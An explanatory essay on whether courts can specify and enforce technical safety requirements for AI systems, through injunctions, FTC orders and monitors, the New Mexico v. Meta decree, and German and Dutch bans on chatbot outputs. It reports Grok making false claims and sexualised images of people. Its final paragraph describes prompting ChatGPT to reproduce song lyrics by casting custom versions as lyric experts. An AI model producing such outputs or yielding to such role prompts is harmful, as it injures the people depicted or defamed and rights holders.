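# Can Courts Specify and Monitor Technical Safety Requirements for AI Systems?

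## Court orders and AI models: the basics

Courts in the United States can make a company pay for harm it caused and order it to behave differently in future. Such orders have long covered how companies design products, and judges and agencies have often appointed outsiders to check compliance. It is not yet settled whether an order can set measurable duties for how an AI model behaves. The question became practical in November 2026, when California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order the company to change its conduct.

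### Injunctions, consent decrees and FTC orders

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, backed by penalties for disobedience. The party that asks for one in a lawsuit can be an injured person, a rival company, a federal agency or a state attorney general. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), for instance, relies on state statutes against unfair competition and public nuisance.

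The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) explains that a judge can issue an injunction at several points in a case. A temporary restraining order prevents imminent harm for a few days. A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are while the case goes on. A judge issues a permanent injunction after deciding who is right, and it lasts indefinitely unless a court sets an end date, changes it or overturns it.

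Every injunction in federal court must meet Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026). The judge must give reasons, state the terms specifically, and describe the required or forbidden acts "in reasonable detail" without referring to another document. The order binds the parties, their officers, employees and lawyers, and anyone acting in concert with them, if they have actual notice of it. State courts, including the one in San Francisco where California filed, follow their own rules.

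A party that disobeys a court order risks contempt, a court's finding that it broke the order. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance or compensate people harmed by the disobedience, and a judge can fine or jail someone until they comply. Criminal contempt punishes disobedience and usually needs a prosecution and a trial. A company that thinks an injunction is wrong can usually appeal at once, but it has to obey in the meantime unless a court puts the order on hold. Rule 70 also lets federal judges have another person carry out the neglected act at the disobedient party's expense. That works well for signing over a deed but is harder to picture for retraining an AI model, since few outsiders would have the files, computers and expertise.

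Many cases settle before trial. If the two sides sign a private settlement and one of them breaks it, the other has to sue for breach of contract. If they ask the judge to enter the settlement as a court order, it becomes a consent decree, and the injured side can go straight to a motion for contempt. The Department of Justice's *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (2023) makes this distinction for suits against public bodies, and it also applies to suits against companies. A judge can approve a federal decree only if it resolves a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, stays within the general scope of the case, and furthers the purposes of the law the case is based on.

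Negotiation changes what an order can contain. After a trial, the judge writes the terms based on what the winning side proved. In a consent decree, the two sides write the terms, and the company's engineers can help with technical detail that a judge would struggle to draft alone. However, the company can refuse any term it dislikes and go to trial instead.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can issue orders without first going to court. Its main consumer protection power covers "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the Commission can start this procedure, which the FTC (2025) describes as follows. The Commission can issue a complaint when it has reason to believe that a company has broken the law. If the company settles, it signs a consent agreement without admitting liability and gives up its right to have a court review the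 order. The Commission then normally takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. If the company contests the complaint, an administrative law judge holds a hearing much like a trial. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the full Commission, and the company can appeal the Commission's decision to a federal court.

Most FTC orders against companies are negotiated, and they often last 20 years. To penalize a company for violating an order, the FTC has to go to a federal district court, which sets a civil penalty for each violation and can add an injunction. For a chatbot with millions of users, the total penalty would depend heavily on how violations are counted, because one faulty filter could be a single violation or one for every conversation it let through. The FTC can also skip its own procedure and ask a federal court for an injunction from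 the start.

### Monitors, assessors and special masters

Judges seldom have the time or training to check whether a company is complying with an order, so the order may provide for a monitor, a person or firm that checks compliance and reports on it. According to the Department of Justice, the parties generally choose a monitor after long negotiation, and the supervising court approves the choice. The monitor works as an officer of the court and is neutral between the two sides. In recommendations written with police forces in mind, the department calls for a yearly cap on fees, renewable terms of two or three years, and public reports, among other things.

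An assessor is an outside professional whom a company hires, under an FTC order, to review its compliance programme. This raises a concern about conflicts of interest, because the assessor is reviewing its own client.

A special master is a person a judge appoints to carry out defined tasks in a case. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 53. Masters* allows an appointment only for duties to which the parties consent, for fact-finding without a jury in exceptional conditions, or for matters before or after trial that no available judge can handle effectively and in time. Disputes over compliance mostly arise after trial. Under the text in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 53*, the appointing order must list the master's duties, including any power to investigate or enforce, and specify when the master may speak privately with the judge or with one side. Some judgments instead set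 up a technical committee, a small group of experts who inspect the company's technology.

Courts use these titles loosely. A study published by the U.S. Courts lists auditors, assessors, examiners, monitors and referees among the names for people who assist judges in this way. It is easier to understand a person's role from who picked them, who pays them and who reads their report than from their title.

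### How a model learns, and why it does not repeat itself

Engineers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They build a large network of simple computing units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between them, called weights, until the network does well on its training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer and penalising those they do not. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

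A judge cannot order the developer to delete the line of code that encourages self-harm, because there is no such line. To change the model itself, the developer trains it further and then tests whether the training worked.

Language models are awkward to test because they can give different answers to the same question. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random, as explained in an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (jmason, 2025). Engineers can stop the random draw by setting a number called the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token. Even at that setting, the answers usually differ.

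The Lab traced most of this to server traffic (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server bundles requests from many users into batches, whose size changes from moment to moment. Different batch sizes lead to slightly different rounding. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. The Lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, a figure repeated in Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). When it changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, every run matched.

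A company could make a test repeatable if a court order required it, but its customers would still be using a version whose answers vary. A single conversation also shows little about how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to some question once in a thousand tries, a tester who asks it a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

### The model and the deployed system

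*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers) together with their architecture. It defines a system as one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that joins the parts. The system includes the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the company places before every conversation, and any database the system consults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Here, "deployed system" means the whole system, including the filters and account rules through which people reach the model.

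A court order can fail if it targets an AI system when the problem lies in the underlying model, or the reverse. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the model may have retained information from that data. In a Chinese case over an app called AlienChat, a court convicted the app's developers for producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to them rather than the underlying model because components they had added to the system had led the model to produce the material. Sun and colleagues also reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found no clear, consistent definition of "AI model" or "AI system", so an order should define both terms.

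The two layers also change at different speeds. Once a model is in use, its parameters usually stay fixed until the developer fine-tunes or replaces it. Full pre-training is slow and expensive, so developers often keep a model current by fine-tuning it further and giving it access to fresh databases. A system prompt or a filter is much easier to change because an engineer can edit it without retraining the model, and users may never notice. An FTC order written today for ChatGPT, which is only four years old, could run until 2046.

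### Design, performance and management requirements

Suppose a court wants to keep a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. It could do this in at least three ways. The wording and numbers in these examples are invented.

| Requirement | What the company must do | Example | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Build the product in a stated way or with a stated feature | When a user mentions suicide, the deployed system shows a crisis-line number and ends any role-play | The feature is there, but it does not help |
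| Performance | Reach a stated result, by whatever means | In 10,000 test conversations, no more than five replies encourage self-harm | The test conversations are unlike the real ones |
| Management | Run a stated process | Before each release, the company assesses the risk of self-harm, tests for it and records what it fixed | The company completes every step and releases a bad chatbot anyway |

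The performance example depends on an evaluation, which is a defined test of behaviour, and a threshold, which is the value that separates compliance from breach. An order never to encourage self-harm is in effect a performance requirement with a threshold of zero. A system that chooses its words by chance, in millions of conversations a day, will probably breach that order eventually.

### A chain of conditions

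Before a court can hold an AI company to a technical safety requirement, several things have to be true together.

1. **The order is specific.** The company has to be able to tell from the text what it must do. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that an order telling a university to "preserve" its women's sports teams during a lawsuit fell short of Rule 65.
2. **The behaviour is measurable.** Two people reading the same reply should mostly agree on whether it encourages self-harm, and the test should bear some relation to ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results before release do not reliably predict risk in the real world.
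3. **Someone can verify compliance.** An outsider needs enough access to run the test, and some assurance that the version under test is the one the public gets.
4. **A competent checker exists.** That person needs the technical skill and also independence from the company.
5. **The terms survive updates.** They should still make sense after the company replaces the model. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) the Supreme Court allowed changes to a consent decree after a significant change in facts or law, but a party has to go back to court and ask.
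6. **The court can judge disputes.** If the monitor and the company's engineers disagree about a test result, a judge has to decide between them.
7. **The law allows the order.** The plaintiff needs a valid claim, and the order has to fit it.

A failure at one link may rule out one kind of order but leave others possible. If nobody can reliably measure whether a chatbot encourages self-harm over months of conversation, a court cannot enforce a ceiling on such replies, but it could still require the crisis-line message, or require the company to test each release and give the results to a monitor. Conversely, if the company replaced its filter with a model that handled the same conversations better unaided, an order naming the filter would be obsolete, but the ceiling would work as before. Failing the legal condition rules out every kind of injunction, however well drafted, because a plaintiff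 needs a valid claim to win one.

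## How specific an enforceable order must be

Federal Rule 65(d) requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail the acts it orders, because a party who disobeys it can be held in contempt. In *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974), the Supreme Court explained that the rule's demands are "no mere technical requirements" because they prevent confusion and keep courts from holding someone in contempt over "a decree too vague to be understood". The Fifth Circuit quoted this passage in 2025 when it rejected an order to "preserve" a university's women's sports teams. The Supreme Court had already reversed a contempt judgment in a 1967 case about a dockworkers' union because the underlying order was too vague to follow.

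The phrase "reasonable detail" is itself rather loose, so the best guide to its meaning is the cases in which orders failed.

### When misreading an order is contempt

Even a careful order leaves room for argument, and a company will tend to read it in its own favour. The Supreme Court dealt with this kind of misreading in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019). Taggart went bankrupt during a business lawsuit and obtained a discharge order, which frees a bankrupt person from earlier debts. His opponents in the lawsuit collected attorney's fees from him anyway. According to Justia's summary of the case, the bankruptcy court held them in contempt, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that a good-faith belief that the order did not apply was a defence, even if the belief was unreasonable.

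In *Taggart*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a test that would have excused anyone who sincerely believed the order allowed their conduct. It also rejected something close to strict liability, under which any violation would be contempt. Under the Court's standard, a party can be held in civil contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred what the party did. *Case Summaries*, from the law firm Patterson Belknap, explains that the Court drew on general principles of contempt. People should have fair notice before a court penalizes them, but sincerity alone does not excuse them. Although *Taggart* is a bankruptcy case, its reasoning comes from the law of injunctions.

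Vague wording therefore hurts whoever wants the order enforced. Suppose a judge orders an AI company to stop its chatbot from giving "dangerous medical advice", and the chatbot tells an adult the usual dose of a common painkiller. The state argues that any dosing advice is dangerous without a doctor, and the company responds that the usual dose is printed on the packet. The judge might prefer the state's reading and still find no contempt, because the company's reading was reasonable. The judge could clarify the order, but the company would face no penalty for the chatbot's earlier replies.

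### LabMD v. FTC

The FTC learned how this applies to technical orders in its case against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. In about 2005 someone at LabMD, probably the billing manager, broke company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. The manager had set the program to share a documents folder, which for almost a year held a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and codes for their laboratory tests. Tiversa, a data security firm, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to get the file.

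The FTC's 2013 complaint against LabMD covered much more than LimeWire. It listed seven general failings, such as inadequate staff training and outdated operating systems, and alleged that together they amounted to unreasonable data security. An administrative law judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not shown that consumers had suffered substantial injury or were likely to. In 2016 the full Commission reversed that decision and ordered LabMD to maintain a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards "appropriate to" the company's size, activities and data. The order was to run for at least 20 years, although LabMD had already stopped operating.

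The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw out the order in June 2018. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice and considered whether the order was enforceable. Rule 65(d) covers court injunctions, and this order came from an agency, but Tjoflat held both to the same standard of specificity because violating either has similar consequences. At the time, a company that violated an FTC order could owe up to $41,484 per violation or per day.

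To show what was wrong with the order, Tjoflat imagined that a court had issued it and that the FTC was now asking for contempt.

1. The FTC tells the judge that LabMD's program lacks some measure, "x", and so is not reasonably designed.
2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x. The FTC's expert, who is equally well qualified, testifies that it does.
3. The judge looks to the order for an answer, but it does not mention x or give any standard for choosing between the experts. The FTC has to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, which is more than the usual standard in civil cases, and it cannot.
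4. If the judge sides with the FTC anyway and orders LabMD to add x, the judge has rewritten the order at a hearing that was only supposed to enforce it. The FTC can then come back for y, and after that for z.

By that point, Tjoflat wrote, the FTC would in effect be LabMD's chief executive and the court its operating officer.

Courts often decide what was reasonable in negligence cases, even when experts disagree about what a careful hospital or engineer would have done. But a negligence verdict compensates someone for past harm, whereas contempt penalizes a party for disobeying a command, so in contempt it matters more that the party could have known what the command was. I still think part of the opinion is too sweeping. Tjoflat described five more detailed items in the order as "equally vague", but one of them was to put a named employee or employees in charge of the security program,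 which a judge could easily check.

The decision leaves considerable room for technical orders. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *LabMD* (2018), cautioned clients against thinking the FTC could no longer regulate data security. Tjoflat gave an example of an order that would have been easy to enforce, which was that LabMD must "eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorized programs on their computers". An auditor can test this strict technical requirement by trying to install an unauthorized program.

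LabMD also fought its order, but most companies settle and waive court review, so a vague order can stand for years until someone tries to enforce it. The ruling binds federal courts in only three states. However, a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national AI company could bring its challenge in the circuit that issued the ruling. The FTC began to write more detailed orders after it lost.

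An order to "maintain reasonable safeguards against harmful outputs" would probably lead to the hearing Tjoflat imagined. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable company uses a second model to check every reply for harmful content, and the company's expert that good training is enough. If the order required the company to run that check on every reply to a user under 18, the experts would have much less to argue about.

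### What the judge refused in New Mexico v. Meta

In August 2026 a state judge in Santa Fe had to decide how much of this detail to impose on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Federal Rule 65(d) does not bind state courts, though some states have copied it. The Idaho Supreme Court's *I.R.C.P. 65. Injunctions and Restraining Orders* repeats its wording almost exactly. The federal rule is still a useful standard for assessing the New Mexico decree, because the judge was also trying to write terms that a court could enforce.

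New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had, in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for users in New Mexico.

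Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court can order a factory to stop its emissions but should not close it or take over production. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it to decide what he could order. He treated the advertising and other content as the factory's product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

Biedscheid refused to order any change to the design of Meta's algorithms. He wrote that the State's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness, had testified that Meta could optimise for educational goals, give more weight to safety and well-being, or measure value to users over a longer period. A judge could not tell from these suggestions how much weight on well-being would be enough. Biedscheid also objected that the changes would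 interfere too much with Meta's business and would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. A more precise request might therefore have failed too.

Biedscheid also found the State's request for a child safety monitor "extremely vague." A pollution monitor usually measures known pollutants and reports whether they are within satisfactory levels. In his view, the State's monitor would have been like one that also chose the pollutants, set the levels and decided whether the factory should make a different product. He added that the decree covered so many subjects that one monitor was unlikely to help with all of them.

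Meta must report on its own compliance every six months, by 30 June and 31 December, and file the reports in the public court record. The State can have any agency or outside expert review Meta's compliance, and can ask the court for further relief or penalties if Meta falls short. Biedscheid left open appointing a monitor or special master later if the parties keep returning to court over a particular term. But he gave the State no right to inspect Meta's systems, so the State's reviewers would start from what Meta chose to report.

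### The terms he ordered

Most of the duties last five years from the date of the decree. Biedscheid wanted "objective, identifiable requirements", and some terms fit that description much better than others.

| Subject | What Meta must do | Could a judge tell whether it complied? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time limit | Limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram | Yes, from usage logs, if Meta knows who is under 18 |
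| Notifications | Send under-18s no push notifications from 10 pm to 7 am, with exceptions for connected users' messages and urgent alerts | Yes, with the same condition |
| Exploitation reports | Have a human review each report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours | Yes, from timestamps |
| Unwanted sexual advances | Offer a "low-friction" and "intuitive" reporting tool and give "prompt feedback" | Only in clear cases |
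| Users under 13 | Attempt to develop a dedicated age-prediction model within two years, using "reasonable best efforts" | Only if Meta did almost nothing |

The 90-hour monthly limit averages three hours a day. According to trial testimony, the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers by time spent on Facebook use it for at least 290 minutes a day, or about 145 hours a month, so the limit should affect the heaviest users.

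*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) points out that many of the changes depend on Meta knowing how old its users are. The decree is weakest on this point. Judge Biedscheid concluded that federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to request personal data from children, even to check their ages, but a few pages later he ordered Meta to request proof of age from users it predicts are under 13. The two passages are hard to reconcile. Meta had proposed the age measures itself, so it may not object, but Biedscheid called them "far from ideal or sufficient".

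### The chatbot clause

The decree also covers Meta's AI chatbots. Meta must "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with the chatbots. It must also prohibit and prevent adults from using a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" a sexualised or romantic interaction with someone under 18.

Prohibiting these conversations and preventing them are different duties. Meta can prohibit them by changing its rules, and anyone can check whether it has. To prevent them, it has to make sure they never happen, which is a performance requirement with a threshold of zero violations. Biedscheid did not define "romantic", name a test or allow for any errors. He also left Meta little room to blame its users. Meta had told the court that teenagers constantly get around its safety tools, and he was unimpressed by its "exasperated surprise" that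 they also misused its chatbots.

There is no fair ground of doubt that the clause covers a chatbot flirting with a user who has given her age as 14. But an adult who asks for help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* is discussing Romeo's romance with a 13-year-old. A parent who asks how to talk to a son about his first girlfriend is discussing a minor's romance too, and an adult who describes being abused as a child is discussing a sexualised interaction with a minor. Biedscheid surely did not mean to stop these conversations. Under the *Taggart* standard, Meta could probably allow them without risking contempt, but a cautious company might block them anyway.

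If Meta's filters were good but imperfect, it could also argue that full compliance was impossible. In the Eleventh Circuit, as Tjoflat noted, a party seeking contempt must show that the defendant was able to comply. If no company can prevent every bad reply, a few failures among millions of conversations may not be contempt. But the clause gives a judge no limit on how many failures to allow. A later section rewrites it as a measurable term.

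### The child-abuse-image clause

The clause on child sexual abuse material does set a numerical target, but the target is harder to apply than it looks. Within 30 days of the decree, Meta had to report its "current rates of detection" of new abuse images to the State and to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports of such images from technology companies. These rates are the baseline, and Meta must report again at least once a year. By the end of the five years, its rate must have "improved by no less than 5% from the Baseline Measurement".

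Suppose the baseline is 80%. Five percent of 80 is 4, so the target could be 84%. But people also say "5%" when they mean five percentage points, and then the target is 85%. For every 1,000 new images, Meta could miss 160 on the first reading and 150 on the second. The gap between the two readings depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Target if 5% means 5% of the baseline | Target if 5% means five percentage points |
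| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 21% | 25% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 80% | 84% | 85% |
| 96% | 100.8% (impossible) | 101% (impossible) |

With a baseline of 20%, the second reading requires five times as much improvement as the first. With a baseline of 96%, Meta could not comply under either reading. One more sentence in the decree would have settled which reading applied. As written, if Meta's result fell between the two targets, there would be a fair ground of doubt about whether it had complied, so a court would probably hold it only to the lower target in a contempt hearing.

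The detection rate itself is much harder to determine. It is the number of images Meta detects divided by the number that exist on its platforms, and nobody has counted the images Meta missed. If Meta detects 8,000 images in a year and misses 2,000, its rate is 80%. If it misses 12,000, its rate is 40%, but Meta can't work out which rate is correct from the 8,000 detected images alone.

None of the ways to estimate the missing number is very good. Reviewers could check a random sample of uploads, but if one upload in a million were an abuse image, they would find about one for every million they checked. Meta could test its software on images that experts have already labelled, but those may differ from the new ones people are sharing. It could also count the images that users reported and its software had missed, but people who trade such images privately are unlikely to report each other.

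Biedscheid had heard expert testimony about a similar problem from Nathaniel Lubin, who said that Meta's public enforcement reports measure the company's "own ability to detect problems" rather than how common the problems are. The judge relied on this testimony when he found the reports inadequate, but he then wrote a term that depends on Meta's own detection figures.

The decree does not specify how to calculate the rate, so Meta can choose a method that produces a low baseline and makes the target easier to reach. It is also unclear whether the rate covers New Mexico or all of Meta's users, and whether Facebook and Instagram need separate figures. The target applies only at the end of the five years, so Meta would not violate the decree if the rate stayed flat for the first four.

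A detection target can also encourage false alarms. Meta could catch more abuse images by setting its software to flag more images overall, and the clause does not limit how many innocent images the software may flag. New Mexico's investigators already have this problem. The commander of the state's internet crimes unit testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". Another term should help by requiring a human to review each report of new abuse images involving New Mexico users before Meta sends it.

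### Features left to legislators

Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations help make Meta's platforms hard for teenagers to stop using, but he declined to restrict them. Other social media companies use the same features, and only Meta was before the court. Restricting Meta alone could drive users to its competitors, where teenagers might be no safer. These features also determine how people see posts and advertisements, so restricting them would again raise the First Amendment and Section 230 problems. He did order changes to push notifications and "like" counts, because they have less to do with content.

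He similarly argued that phone companies and app stores might be able to help verify ages, but that he had no jurisdiction over them. He also observed that parliaments, rather than courts in individual cases, had set the limits on social media in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia. For the features he left alone, he relied mainly on warnings and education.

The competition argument is reasonable but limited, because the 90-hour cap also applies only to Meta, and a teenager who reaches it can open TikTok. Biedscheid seems to have weighed how much each measure would hurt Meta rather than applying a firm rule against burdening one company. A judge in a case against a single AI company would face the same choice, since a user who dislikes one chatbot's restrictions can easily switch to another.

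### After the decree

Meta said it would appeal, according to Huamani and Schuettler. Apparently no court had ruled on an appeal or granted a stay by early December 2026. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses while an appeal is pending, but Biedscheid did not say whether Meta may also postpone the changes. Huamani and Schuettler reported that Meta had no deadline to introduce the new measures. Most have none, but a few do, including the baseline report on abuse images.

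The money alone may not change much. The jury's penalties and the fund total $942 million, or about 1.6% of Meta's 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion, and investors seemed unconcerned, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Torrez said the ruling should prompt lawmakers and Congress to act, according to KUNM's *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers* (2026).

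In October another New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). That judgment came in a separate case and did not change Biedscheid's decree.

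## Orders that ban particular outputs

The simplest order a court can make about a generative model bans a specified output, as in the New Mexico clause that requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic chatbot conversations with minors. Courts in Germany and the Netherlands issued at least four such bans between September 2025 and May 2026. The claimant can often prove a breach with a screenshot, but the company may be unable to guarantee compliance.

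### From one sentence to a whole category

The narrowest of the four bans concerns a single post. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly relied on state funding. The list included Campact, a political campaign group. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered no evidence that it had. Hamburg's regional court (Landgericht) banned xAI from making or spreading the statement about Campact (LG Hamburg, 2025). The order quotes Grok's post word for word and gives the account, the date and the user Grok was answering. The court held xAI responsible even though software had written the post, because xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on its own account.

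LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, banned a set of claims rather than one text. Google's AI overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, had described a publisher as using subscription traps and other shady practices, partly by linking it to unrelated companies. The court barred Google from making eight listed claims about the publisher and seven about one of its subsidiaries. It found the ban specific enough because it had attached screenshots of the overviews.

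An earlier Munich ruling, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerned nine German songs. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would give slightly altered versions of the lyrics to anyone who asked. The court banned OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in the chatbot's answers, whether in whole, in part or in adapted form. It also banned OpenAI from keeping copies inside the models. A filter could satisfy the first ban but not the second, because the lyrics would still be in the weights. OpenAI said that training a new model takes six months. The court thought OpenAI could reasonably be expected to train one, and gave it no grace period.

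The broadest ban came from the Amsterdam District Court (2026). In late December 2025, X began letting users edit posted photos with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, sued xAI and two companies that run X. The court banned xAI from making or spreading sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands who have not expressly consented, and from producing or distributing child pornography, as Dutch law defines it, in the Netherlands. The two X companies may not offer Grok on the platform while xAI is in breach.

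xAI therefore has to recognise a banned image it has never seen before, and one of the criteria is where the person in it lives. Grok does not check that, so Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI can no longer offer the undressing function anywhere in the world.

| Case | Date | Maximum penalty | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | 23 September 2025 | €250,000 per breach | Preliminary injunction; unclear whether it is final |
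| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich | 11 November 2025 | €250,000 per breach | Appeal pending in April 2026 |
| Offlimits v. xAI and X, Amsterdam | 26 March 2026 | €100,000 per day, up to €10 million per company | Interim order, enforceable at once |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | 28 May 2026 | €250,000 per breach | Preliminary injunction; unclear whether Google appealed |

The law professor Förster (2026) reported that the lyrics case had been appealed. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce the two lyrics bans if it deposits €200,000 for each as security. *Campact v. XAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the status of the Hamburg order as unknown.

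### Fines per breach and penalties per day

A German court includes the threat of a fine in the ban. If the claimant finds a breach, the claimant can return to the court, which can fine the company up to €250,000 per breach, payable to the state. If the court cannot collect a fine, it can order detention instead, which in the Google case would apply to members of the company's management. Courts can treat closely connected breaches as one. Otherwise, 10,000 breaches at the maximum rate would cost the company €2.5 billion.

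A Dutch court sets the amount of the penalty in advance, and the penalty builds up without a further ruling, although the company can dispute in court that it broke the order. The claimant keeps the money. xAI owes €100,000 for each day, or part of a day, on which it fails to comply. The same penalty applies if it fails to tell Offlimits in writing how it has complied. The penalty would reach its €10 million cap after 100 days of breach. Further breaches would then cost xAI nothing under this order, and Offlimits would have to ask for a new penalty.

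Under the Dutch order, xAI owes the same penalty whether Grok makes one banned image in a day or 10,000. Under the German system, the penalty can differ, but only if someone finds the images and asks the court to act on them.

### The core doctrine

Under the German core doctrine (*Kerntheorie*), a court order banning one act also covers acts that are the same in substance. The judge identifies what made the original act unlawful and asks whether the new act shares that feature. Without the doctrine, a company could escape a ban on an advertisement by changing one word, and the Hamburg order would be almost useless, since Grok is unlikely to write the same post to the same user again.

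Under the doctrine, the judge who enforces the ban can extend it only to conduct that the first court has in effect already assessed. A fine is partly a punishment, so the company must be able to tell beforehand what the court has forbidden. If the new output raises a new legal question, the claimant has to bring a new case.

Dutch courts often write broad bans but enforce them narrowly, so that an act is a breach only if nobody could seriously doubt that the ban covers it. This is close to the American "no fair ground of doubt" standard from *Taggart*. A US judge who wanted an order to reach as far as the Hamburg one would do better to write the variations into the text, and would face free-speech limits that the German court did not.

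### A repeat, a paraphrase and an attack

If Grok repeats the line about Campact word for word in a reply to someone else, the core doctrine covers the new post, because the statement was unlawful regardless of who the user was. xAI could have stopped the repeat with a simple text filter. The result would be less certain if Grok gave the same answer in a private chat in its own app, because the Hamburg court relied on how xAI had presented the statement on its X account. The Google ruling rests on a wider ground that would cover the app as well. LG München I held Google responsible because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users and was the only one with influence over its algorithms.

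If Grok wrote that taxpayers pay for most of Campact's work, this should also be a breach, because it makes the same false claim in new words. The heise online report *LG Hamburg* read the order this way and said xAI must ensure that its AI no longer makes the claim. A statement that some of Campact's partners receive public grants would be a different claim, and Campact would probably need a new order to ban it.

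Text filters do little to stop paraphrases. A filter that blocked every sentence linking Campact with federal money would also block the correct answer, that Campact says it gets none. xAI could have a second model check the meaning of each reply, but that model would make mistakes too.

The Google ruling also suggests a limit on such bans. The publisher asked the court to forbid the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means. The court refused because neither overview contained that claim, which was at most a conclusion readers might draw.

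The lyrics ban expressly covers altered versions, so GEMA has less need of the core doctrine. The ban is less clear about how short a "part" of a lyric can be. One of the nine songs is Rolf Zuckowski's "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" ("How lovely that you were born"), a phrase many Germans would write in a birthday card. If ChatGPT writes it in a birthday message, OpenAI has arguably reproduced part of the lyrics. Copyright normally protects a fragment only if it is original enough on its own, so a judge would probably not find a violation, but an engineer building the filter cannot be sure.

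Courts differ on the third case, in which a user sets out to defeat the safeguards. In the lyrics case, LG München I held OpenAI responsible because simple prompts had produced the lyrics, but it accepted that control might pass to a user who provokes an output. It did not say how much provocation that would take. The court counted GEMA's prompts as simple even though, in some tests, GEMA's lawyers had gone beyond a plain question by setting up custom versions of the chatbot, telling them that they were experts who knew every song lyric, and switching off web search.

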